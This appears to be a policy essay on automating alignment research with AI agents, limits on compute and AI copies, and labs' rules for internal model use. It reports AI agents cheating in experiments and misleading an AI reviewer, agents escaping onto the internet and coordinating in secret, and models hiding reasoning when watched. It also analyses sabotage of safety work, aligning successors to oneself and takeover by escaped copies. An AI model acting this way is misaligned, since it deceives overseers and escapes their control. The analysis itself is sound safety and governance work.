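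They also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't see any results. The agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas on all seven faults, after about six hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't a fair contest, because the people had one attempt, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. The tests on new benchmarks make it unlikely that the gains are just luck. The comparison does show that agents can search through known kinds of solutions cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

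In another part of the study, closer to what developers hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. By this measure, a weaker system had aligned a stronger one nearly as well as the full training did, although the early version had already had some alignment training and the audit covered only those ten faults.

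The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. Only the resubmissions worked. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that AI monitors caught, and the monitor that confirmed the cases was the same model as the agents that cheated. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

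A second experiment gave agents a more demanding task and got much worse results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question, about how to control the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

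Both rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired their own software and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Neither agent used half of its budget for running the model.

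Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, also co-authored the study. However, a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, and the graders' specific complaints are hard to attribute to bias. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when their evidence contradicted those claims, which is a good sign about their honesty, though not about their judgement.

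OpenAI's claim falls between the two experiments. In September 2026, the company announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Such a system could speed up safety research considerably, but it isn't the independent researcher that the Superalignment plan required.

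### Why checkable answers matter

Automatic tests could grade every method in the Chen experiment. In the Kirgis experiment, experts had to judge whether the work answered the question. OpenAI's intern does tasks that are already well defined, which usually makes them easier to check. So AI has done best at research where success is easy to recognise.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, in which people can learn from experiments, from conceptual research, in which they must judge whether an argument is right. He is more hopeful about automating empirical research, and suggests using its results to help with conceptual research. The King Lear problem, predicting how an AI will behave once it has power, is largely conceptual. Nobody can safely test this by giving an AI power, so people might accept a confident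 but mistaken answer.

Chen and colleagues describe similar limits. An agent can't improve a score for a fault nobody has discovered, or one so rare that nobody has built a test for it. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, so one trial could take a week instead of half an hour. Capabilities research gets faster feedback, so alignment could improve steadily and still fall behind.

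The faults most relevant to a takeover are rare and hard to provoke, so excellent scores on all ten faults in the Chen experiment would reveal very little about them. Such scores might also make people overconfident, because the measurable part of alignment would improve quickly and visibly while the rest barely changed.

So far, AI seems to be gaining dangerous abilities before the ability to do open-ended research. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to answer an open-ended research question in the Kirgis experiment, yet some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on the same model. Neither is strong evidence about human-level AI. But if the pattern continued, AI could reach the danger threshold before it had the judgement to do the hardest safety research.

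### Would a capable researcher want to help?

An AI that is very good at alignment research may still not want the research to succeed. Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, argues that the ability to do the research would undermine the willingness to help. Instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, so a good researcher must be able to work out what people really want and reconcile competing values. An AI with this skill could apply it to itself. It would also think for what amounts to years about the motives of AI systems and where they lead. It would then notice that its own values differ from ours and wonder why it should help people correct them.

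Rogero expects AI systems to fail at alignment research. They might be as stumped as people are, visibly make no progress, or be confidently wrong. Or they might understand the problem well enough to see that solving it is against their interests. He gives a 2% chance that AI companies will find and maintain a level of capability at which a system can solve alignment but won't notice and act on its own misalignment.

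Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, replied that he had never assumed such systems would be unaware of their misalignment, and that people might still get useful work out of them. Rogero doubts this because he suspects that any AI able to solve alignment could also escape control.

Greenblatt, in the same discussion, questions the assumption that the AI is misaligned. Rogero thinks the plan implies misalignment, because people who could build a powerful system with the right goals wouldn't need its help to solve alignment. Greenblatt answers that it may be much easier to align a system just capable enough to take over the research than one that is wildly superhuman. The system would have to keep pursuing the aims people gave it, even on work that is hard to check, and not turn against them once it understood its own motives and options better, but it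 wouldn't need to share all human values. He thinks developers are reasonably likely to get this by default, although he calls achieving it reliably "probably hard".

This is by far the strongest reply to Rogero, because it accepts that a capable AI will understand itself. His argument then depends on whether what the AI learns about itself would give it a reason to rebel. He believes it would, because partial alignment, in his view, makes powerful systems almost no safer until the problem is nearly solved. That seems too pessimistic for human-level systems, which might lose if they rebelled, though he may well be right about a system that was sure to win.

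Greenblatt also concedes that if people handed all safety work to AI systems, those systems would be able to take over almost by definition, because they would be managing the defences against themselves. AI systems in the sweet spot can therefore help a lot with research but can't fully automate it. A developer that wants to stop supervising the work has to enter the spicy zone and trust the systems' motives.

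A misaligned human-level system might do alignment research very well, but use it to align its successor to itself. It would have a reason to do this if, as suggested earlier, it feared a stronger successor with different aims. The successor could pass most of the tests people care about, because it would be competent, consistent and well-behaved under supervision. Carlsmith calls a more ordinary version of the problem "differential sabotage", in which AI systems do worse work on safety than on capabilities because they don't want the safety work to succeed.

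Research can also go wrong without any such motive. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects that if AI progress is very fast, models will by default aim for high scores in training and carry that aim into the real world. A model with that aim, if assigned to do research, would try to produce whatever its reviewers rate highly. In the AI 2027 scenario, a model called Agent-3 more or less tries to align its successor, Agent-4. It fails partly because it can't tell success from failure, and partly because the people in charge won't give up performance for safety.

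### The dispute over handing power to AI

A related argument became public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Their argument, similar to the one for self-driving cars, is that if AI clearly makes better decisions than people and saves lives, insisting on human control begins to look irrational or even unethical.

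Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". He told Mills that this expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who holds it thinks a handover is good.

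Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people have always defended autocracy as faster and more decisive, and that the argument against it "applies word for word against governance by AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Amodei separated the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work. Amodei said his view on the second question was mixed. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

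*Obsolete*, a publication critical of the AI industry, rejected Amodei's appeal to democracy in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. It argued that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such a technology at all, and that asking the public how to adjust it afterwards comes too late.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a car or a cancer drug, but alignment research doesn't fit neatly on either side. It is a specific task, but it determines the goals of later, more powerful systems. If AI chooses the research questions, designs the tests and judges the results, it has great influence over the future, even if no government has given it any authority. People could keep every formal power and still approve whatever it recommends because they no longer understand the alternatives. Carlsmith lists this among his concerns. Even AI systems that behave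 as intended could leave people with less understanding of the work and less control over it.

Others were arguing at the same time about whether a company should build dangerous AI to get such help. The blogger Scott Alexander defends what he calls "plan C", in which companies that take safety seriously would build very powerful AI with as large a lead as possible, then work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as an openly aggressive race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to build powerful AI first.

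The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's conduct fits a plan of this sort. In CA23's view, the company will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let the intelligence explosion continue. CA23 gives several arguments for the plan but expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a month with AI doing nine-tenths of the work would produce about seven months' worth of research, which would be useful but very little given how much would depend on it.

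### What people would have to finish before delegating

People can already delegate research to AI systems when they can check the answers, as in the Chen experiment. Before they stop supervising other research, they need much more, most obviously good evidence that the systems would neither join a takeover nor quietly do bad work. The systems can help gather this evidence, but they can't be the only ones to judge it, because a dishonest system would vouch for itself as readily as an honest one.

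They would also have to learn to grade work that has no automatic score. The Kirgis experiment suggests that researchers could start by answering difficult alignment questions in private, then giving the same questions to AI and comparing the results. If experts often accept AI answers they later find to be wrong, the developer isn't ready to hand over questions that nobody has answered. Each set of questions takes months of skilled human work, so this testing has to begin well before the systems are good enough to do the research.

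The developer needs to secure the weights before it runs such systems, since a thief could use the same AI researchers to improve capabilities. It also needs to reserve computing power for safety in a way that later management can't easily reverse. A public promise wasn't enough to secure computing power for the Superalignment team, and at the danger threshold the people building the next model would want that power even more.

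Some people also have to still understand the research well enough to reject it. That means training and paying human alignment researchers when AI makes them look least necessary. They would have to be free to reject results their employer wants to use.

Finally, the developer has to decide what it will do if the AI systems doing the research fail. An honest system might report that it doesn't know how to align its successor and that nobody should build one yet. This would be among the most valuable things it could find out, but only if the developer has decided beforehand to stop in that case. Otherwise the developer will be strongly tempted to train the system until it gives a more convenient answer.

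## Limits on compute and on the number of copies

Automated alignment research would need a large number of AI copies, and Karnofsky argues that large numbers of copies are also what make human-level AI dangerous. If he is right, governments should care how much compute is available to run such systems, whereas current laws mostly concern the compute used to train them.

### What existing rules measure

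The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test to decide which companies must disclose their safety practices. A 2023 order by President Biden required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) explains the appeal of these thresholds. For years, models improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation to train them. A threshold therefore let regulators focus on the few most capable models and leave the rest of the industry alone.

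None of these thresholds is a ceiling, however. A company that meets its duties may train as large a model as it can afford, and run as many copies as its chips allow. That number depends on two things:

number of copies = computing speed available ÷ computing speed each copy needs

The size of the training run doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose each copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure in Karnofsky's copy arithmetic, and a developer has 10,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that each perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the developer could use the chips fully, it could run 100,000 copies. With ten times the chips it could run a million, and if better software also halved the compute each copy needs, it could run two million. Training compute is the same in all three cases, so a law based only on training compute would treat them alike.

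### More computation per task

Training thresholds are also becoming a poorer guide to ability, because developers increasingly rely on the extra computation per task that Greenblatt describes, which Ord calls inference scaling. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times more training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, uses 10,000 times more computation per task and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

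Inference scaling reduces the number of copies, though. If each copy uses 100 times more computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many. With 10,000 times more, hardware that could have run a million copies can run only a hundred. Like Greenblatt, Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Policymakers could then see what such systems do, and safety researchers could study them, before the systems changed the economy.

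This protection could disappear quickly. Developers can train a new model to give immediately the answers that an older model needed long computation to reach, then let the new model compute for longer and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in roughly this way. After 40 days of training, it was far better than any human when it searched through possible moves, and it still played at a professional level without searching. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models. If it did, a system that had needed too much compute to run in large numbers could need far less, and the number of copies running on the same chips could jump from hundreds to millions.

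He would adjust the thresholds rather than drop them. Regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to reason for longer, or test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Europe's rules are more flexible on this than California's. Its code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account, and its AI Office can class a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. These changes would make it easier to recognise a dangerous model, but they wouldn't limit how many copies of it a company could run.

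### Limiting training

A strict enough limit on training would prevent a dangerous population of copies by stopping anyone from creating the model. In a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the US and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

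To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have 120 days to place it in a declared facility. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show how it was used, and inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work to check the declarations. Owners would have to switch off chips that nobody could monitor well enough. New chips would be fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones.

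The cut-off of 16 chips follows from the training limits. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner below the cut-off could hardly break the ban. A lower cut-off would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

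The draft is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop development earlier, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. One reason is that such a system might quickly design much better ones. Another is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues think controlling use is more invasive and much harder to verify.

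Their own methods work less well if the danger comes from running copies of an existing model. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit a data centre with slow cables and be fairly confident that it wasn't training a large model. But slow cables wouldn't stop it from running copies. The exemption for small clusters would also stop being safe. At Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, 16 H100s could run up to 160 human-level copies, and 3,000 such clusters, scattered around the world with no monitoring, could run nearly half a million.

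A training limit also weakens with time, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. They think governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Human-level AI would undermine this check as well, since anyone with the weights and some hidden chips would have AI researchers that wouldn't appear on any list of scientists.

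A training limit fits the human-level premise well, as long as governments adopt it before the dangerous model exists. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought it wasn't obvious that any existing model could do much to bring superintelligence closer. That is harder to say now that OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern. A treaty negotiated today would probably need some rules on inference from the start. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist.

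### Limiting copies and their speed

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits on running AI as well as on training it. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system computes at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach the speed cap. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, that many chips could run a million human-level copies.

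The limit applies to each system separately, so it doesn't cap the total number of copies in the world. Aguirre defines a system's speed as the computation behind each new output in a series, divided by the time between outputs. He counts the computation of every AI model whose work feeds into that output, going back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. A million copies that pass their work to one another would therefore count as a single system at the limit, while a million copies that each serve a different customer would count as a million small systems.

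The definition covers openly organised groups of copies quite well. It would be less useful against copies that start out separate and later coordinate in secret, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because nobody would have declared them as one system.

The cap on total computation also limits how long a system can work alone. Running at the maximum speed, a system would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and would reach it sooner once its training is counted. It would then have to stop until a person had made a real contribution to its input. This is useful if the worry is a large AI workforce running for months with little human involvement, but regulators would have to decide what counts as a significant change to the input, and companies would be tempted to make only a token edit.

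The caps probably would not prevent human-level AI. Karnofsky assumed a training run of 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a system of the same ability would fit under the cap after a little over six years. Aguirre expects that an international agency might have to lower the limit to compensate. He also says that limits on computation are unlikely to prevent human-level systems powerful enough to do serious damage unless the limits are quite low. The caps are mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

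A cap on the number of copies would have to apply to the total computation available to human-level models across all owners. A government that wanted at most 100,000 copies at human speed would license 10^19 FLOP per second in total and give each developer a share. Limiting computation would make more sense than counting copies, because a developer could get around a limit on copies by running fewer of them faster.

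Much of the checking could happen inside the chips, using features that Aguirre describes. A chip could stop after a licensed amount of computation until a "governor", such as a regulator, renewed its permission. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The governor could also check the chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message, since no signal travels faster than light. Permission could require signatures from several governments, so that none of them controlled the system alone.

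Aguirre thinks current chips already have what a first version of such controls needs, and notes that phone makers can already lock stolen phones remotely. But Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around such controls today, and that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a competent state. They want inspectors on site until then.

The phone comparison seems good enough for companies that have a lot to lose by breaking the law. It is much weaker for rival states and for the copies themselves, an adversary that neither proposal is mainly designed for. Human-level systems with expert knowledge of computer security would have their own reasons to look for flaws in the meter.

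Inference is also harder to locate than training. Ord notes that a company can spread inference over many sites, while a big training run benefits from having its chips in one place. The more AI depends on inference, the less governments can learn by watching the largest data centres.

### Limiting what copies may operate

A million copies that can only answer questions are less dangerous than ten thousand with control of a power grid. Karnofsky observes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that if AI systems already operated large numbers of drones, they might be able to defend some territory of their own fairly easily. Governments could keep copies away from weapons, critical infrastructure and the development of new AI, or require a person's approval for anything they do in those areas.

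Someone would have to list the systems that are off limits, keep their passwords and controls separate, and log every action the copies take. Regulators could audit the logs and test whether a copy can get into the systems on the list. This would be familiar work for banks and nuclear plants. Restricting access this way needs far less international coordination than a limit on chips, at least for civilian uses, and it lets companies run as many copies as they like for harmless work.

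In a broader version, Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would regulate them more strictly the more of the three they combine. A system strong in two would need registration, independent audits and a reasoned case that it is safe. One strong in all three, which includes human-level AI, would need a government-approved safety plan before training. Before anyone used it, its developer would also have to guarantee that it was controllable and had an off switch that nobody could remove. The developer would be liable for any harm the system caused, even without negligence, while developers who kept their systems weak, narrow or passive could claim more lenient treatment. If human-level AI is dangerous, these rules matter more than his caps, because a system could stay under both caps and still help with a takeover.

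Limits on access also have serious weaknesses. Outsiders mostly can't see whether the limits are in place. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the software inside has permission to launch a drone, and a government could change that permission in minutes. Rival states would have little reason to trust each other's promises, particularly about weapons. Companies tend to expand an AI's access through many small decisions that each save somebody time.

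The limits also rely on copies staying where people put them. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Limits on access work best against systems that mostly follow rules, and less well against a population of copies that has decided to break them.

AI development may be the hardest area to close off to AI copies. Companies gain most from using AI there, and copies would also do alignment research there. A complete ban would prevent the copies from corrupting their successors, but it would rule out nearly all the help that Leike and Carlsmith hope for.

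### Few copies in a world full of chips

Karnofsky himself raises the main objection to limits on copies in an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. If people deliberately ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computing power, the rest would still be there, and anyone able to buy or rent enough of it could start a large population of copies. Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed the post with Karnofsky, describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

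A single copy could start a takeover if it escaped its developer's control. Like a larger population, it could get servers through human allies and then multiply. To outsiders, this might look like an ordinary investment firm renting computers. A stolen model could spread the same way with its new owner's help. Karnofsky therefore thinks that, in this scenario, people should worry about any AI that can find enough security holes to escape, and he considers computer security generally poor.

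A low starting number gives little protection if escaped copies can multiply. Suppose the law allows 10,000 copies of a human-level AI worldwide, ten more escape, and the escaped population doubles every month. There would be about 10,000 escaped copies after ten months, as many as the legal ones, and about ten million after twenty months.

At Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy uses, 10,000 copies would need only about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that intelligence services could find a data centre of that size. Ten million copies would need about a million H100s, which would be extremely hard to hide in one place, though less so if the copies rented them in small lots under many names. The example assumes that the copies could keep finding money and hardware at the same rate, which would become harder as their number grew, and that nobody would notice for almost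 two years.

Escaped copies could probably outbid ordinary customers for chips that are already in use, much as Byrnes expects an AI company to do. A cap might make this easier at first. If the law forbids the most profitable use of AI chips, demand for them falls, and the escaped copies can rent them for less. Over several years the effect could reverse, because chipmakers would make fewer chips.

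A world with many copies offers some protection that the capped world lacks. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* notes that a lone AI would face little competition for server space if people had created few others. Where millions of copies are at work, newcomers have to compete with them for chips, and loyal copies can help look for intruders. But this is reassuring only if most of those copies are loyal, and someone sure of that would have little reason to cap their number.

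High running costs would slow the spread of human-level AI. If human-level performance took 100 times more computation than Karnofsky assumed, 16 H100s could run one or two copies instead of 160. Ord argues that high running costs would also make stolen weights less valuable, since the thief would still have to pay for inference. The early period, when systems are expensive to run, might therefore be a good time to bring chips under control, though that period could be short.

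The objection is convincing against a cap that covers only what companies deploy, but limits on copies could still be useful if governments also secured computing power or kept it scarce. Securing it would require cloud companies to know who their customers are and what they run, and chips to work only with a licence. To keep it scarce, governments could limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, as the MIRI draft would allow, or go much further and destroy most of the existing chips.

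Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips. They estimate that a country starting without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against destruction because they think monitoring can work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. This is reasonable while no existing model is dangerous. If a human-level model had already escaped, it could run on any chip outside the monitoring system, and the case for keeping chips scarce would be much stronger.

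### What fewer copies would cost in research

Limits on copies also reduce the labour available for alignment research. Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A developer runs 100,000 human-level copies at five times human speed for six months. They supply

100,000 copies × 5 × 0.5 years = 250,000 researcher-years

With a tenth of the copies (10,000 instead of 100,000), the developer gets 25,000 researcher-years but may get much more than a tenth of the results. A larger group has the communication costs that Grace mentions, and its members may also duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments.

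A simple way to model this is to assume that monthly results are proportional to the number of copies raised to some power. A power of 1 means extra copies never become less useful, and lower powers mean returns diminish faster. Nobody knows the right value for alignment research, so the powers in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed power | Gain from doubling the copies | Results in six months with a tenth of the copies | Time for a tenth of the copies to match the full workforce |
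|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 62% | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 32% | 1.6 years |
| 0.3 | 23% | 50% | 1 year |

If results scale with workforce size to the power of 0.5, a developer that gives up nine-tenths of its workforce loses about two-thirds of its results, or could get the same results about 13 months later. This could be worthwhile if the smaller workforce is much safer and nobody else gets ahead in the meantime, but it would be a very bad choice if a rival builds superintelligence during those 13 months.

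The right power probably differs between kinds of work. Thousands of similar experiments are easy to split among copies, so a cap would slow that work a lot. If alignment depends instead on one new idea that is very hard to find, as Lermen fears it might, the last 90,000 copies may add little, and the cap would slow progress less than the number of lost researcher-years suggests.

A cap on the number of copies may also reduce the danger more than it reduces research. If the work of a takeover splits among copies more easily than research does, a tenth of the copies might have close to a tenth of the capacity for a takeover while producing a third of the research. This is probably the best argument for a cap. However, defensive work such as checking software for security holes also splits easily, so it would shrink just as much.

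None of the proposed limits would necessarily stop the developer in the example. Running its 100,000 copies at five times human speed would require about 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, half of Aguirre's speed cap. The MIRI draft would forbid training new human-level models, but its training limits wouldn't reduce the number of copies of a model that already existed.

A rule that limited only the number of copies could make them harder to supervise. The developer could run 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed and still get 250,000 researcher-years from about the same amount of computing. The research might also be better, since fewer copies would have to coordinate. Such speeds are plausible, since Ord cites an estimate by Amodei that AI systems already work at 10 to 100 times human speed. But each copy would do a year's work in about a week, and people would need about a year to check it. A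 cap meant to keep people in charge would therefore have to limit the speed of each copy as well as the total computation, which would make some of the research take longer.

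## Rules for internal use and the timing of a slowdown

If human-level AI could take over, a new model may reach the danger threshold during internal use, before its release. Rules that apply only at release would then come too late, and so might a slowdown planned for the last months before superintelligence.

### Work that outsiders never see

Suppose a company finishes training a human-level model in March and releases it in June. In those three months, the company runs 100,000 copies at human speed, which amounts to 25,000 years of work. The copies write code for the next training run, produce and grade its data, and maintain the software that monitors them. By the time anyone checks whether the model is fit for release, it has helped shape its successor.

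Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems and that the human role is shrinking at every step, according to Scientific American.

Internal use also exposes faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A complete ban on internal use would therefore remove a good way of finding problems, but a trial with a few hundred closely watched copies is very different from using 100,000 copies to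 build the next model.

Keeping a model inside the company also makes it harder to steal. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the Christiano interview, protecting weights from a state seems impossible once they run on several cloud companies' servers around the world. A developer has at least some chance of protecting an internal model, especially if the model helps to defend itself. But outsiders then know less about what the model is doing, unless the company gives them access.

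### What sets off a check

OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, self-improvement becomes Critical when a model is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or when it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

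OpenAI lists the abilities most relevant to Karnofsky's scenario (long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards) only as areas for research. It is still developing ways to assess them and has not made the same commitments about them. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

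Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a trigger closer to human level. The 2025 version called for stronger protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, such as the one from August.

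The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to covering large internal populations. It calls for a safety review before release when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and extends that review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also includes an exploratory level for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to seriously undermine human control.

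None of these triggers matches the risk of takeover by many copies of a human-level AI. Automating a junior researcher's job is fairly close to human-level AI, while OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is closer to superintelligence. But both depend on what a model can do, not on how many copies are running, so a company could go from 1,000 copies to a million without crossing a new level. A trigger based on Karnofsky's argument would require a new review whenever a company ran ten times more copies, for example, or gave them control of training, monitoring or security.

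Competition could also weaken the rules a company already has. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, criticises a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can do this only if overall risk does not increase. Companies can see what their rivals release but not how they use their models internally, so each might assume that the others are being less careful.

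### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aerospace, car and nuclear companies have used safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes an ideal safety case as one that covers a system from development until after people have started using it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

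Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These details come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, which also describes a rule that training should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time. Developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing data or grading other models, so they can undo its influence. Such tracing would help considerably with the hidden work in the example above.

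Other guidelines concern the evidence. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists tamper-proof records of what agents did, manual checks of training data, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write what they reward.

Rodriguez shows why good evidence is hard to get. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers informed OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. If a safety case were required, executives would have to explain such a decision in writing, but they could still make the same decision.

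As The Indian Express points out, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a wider process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools. Its safety group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

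Reviewing a model before internal use is a real improvement on checking it at release. But a model that passes this review could still be dangerous if many more copies run than the review assumed. A safety case for human-level AI could specify the number of copies and the access for which its argument holds, just as engineers certify a bridge for a maximum load.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, for quite different reasons.

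| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be critically good at hacking | Some internal use with tools, reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the models meant for release, a few weeks for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days |
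| Anthropic, November | No incident, but higher safety and security standards | Pre-training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks |

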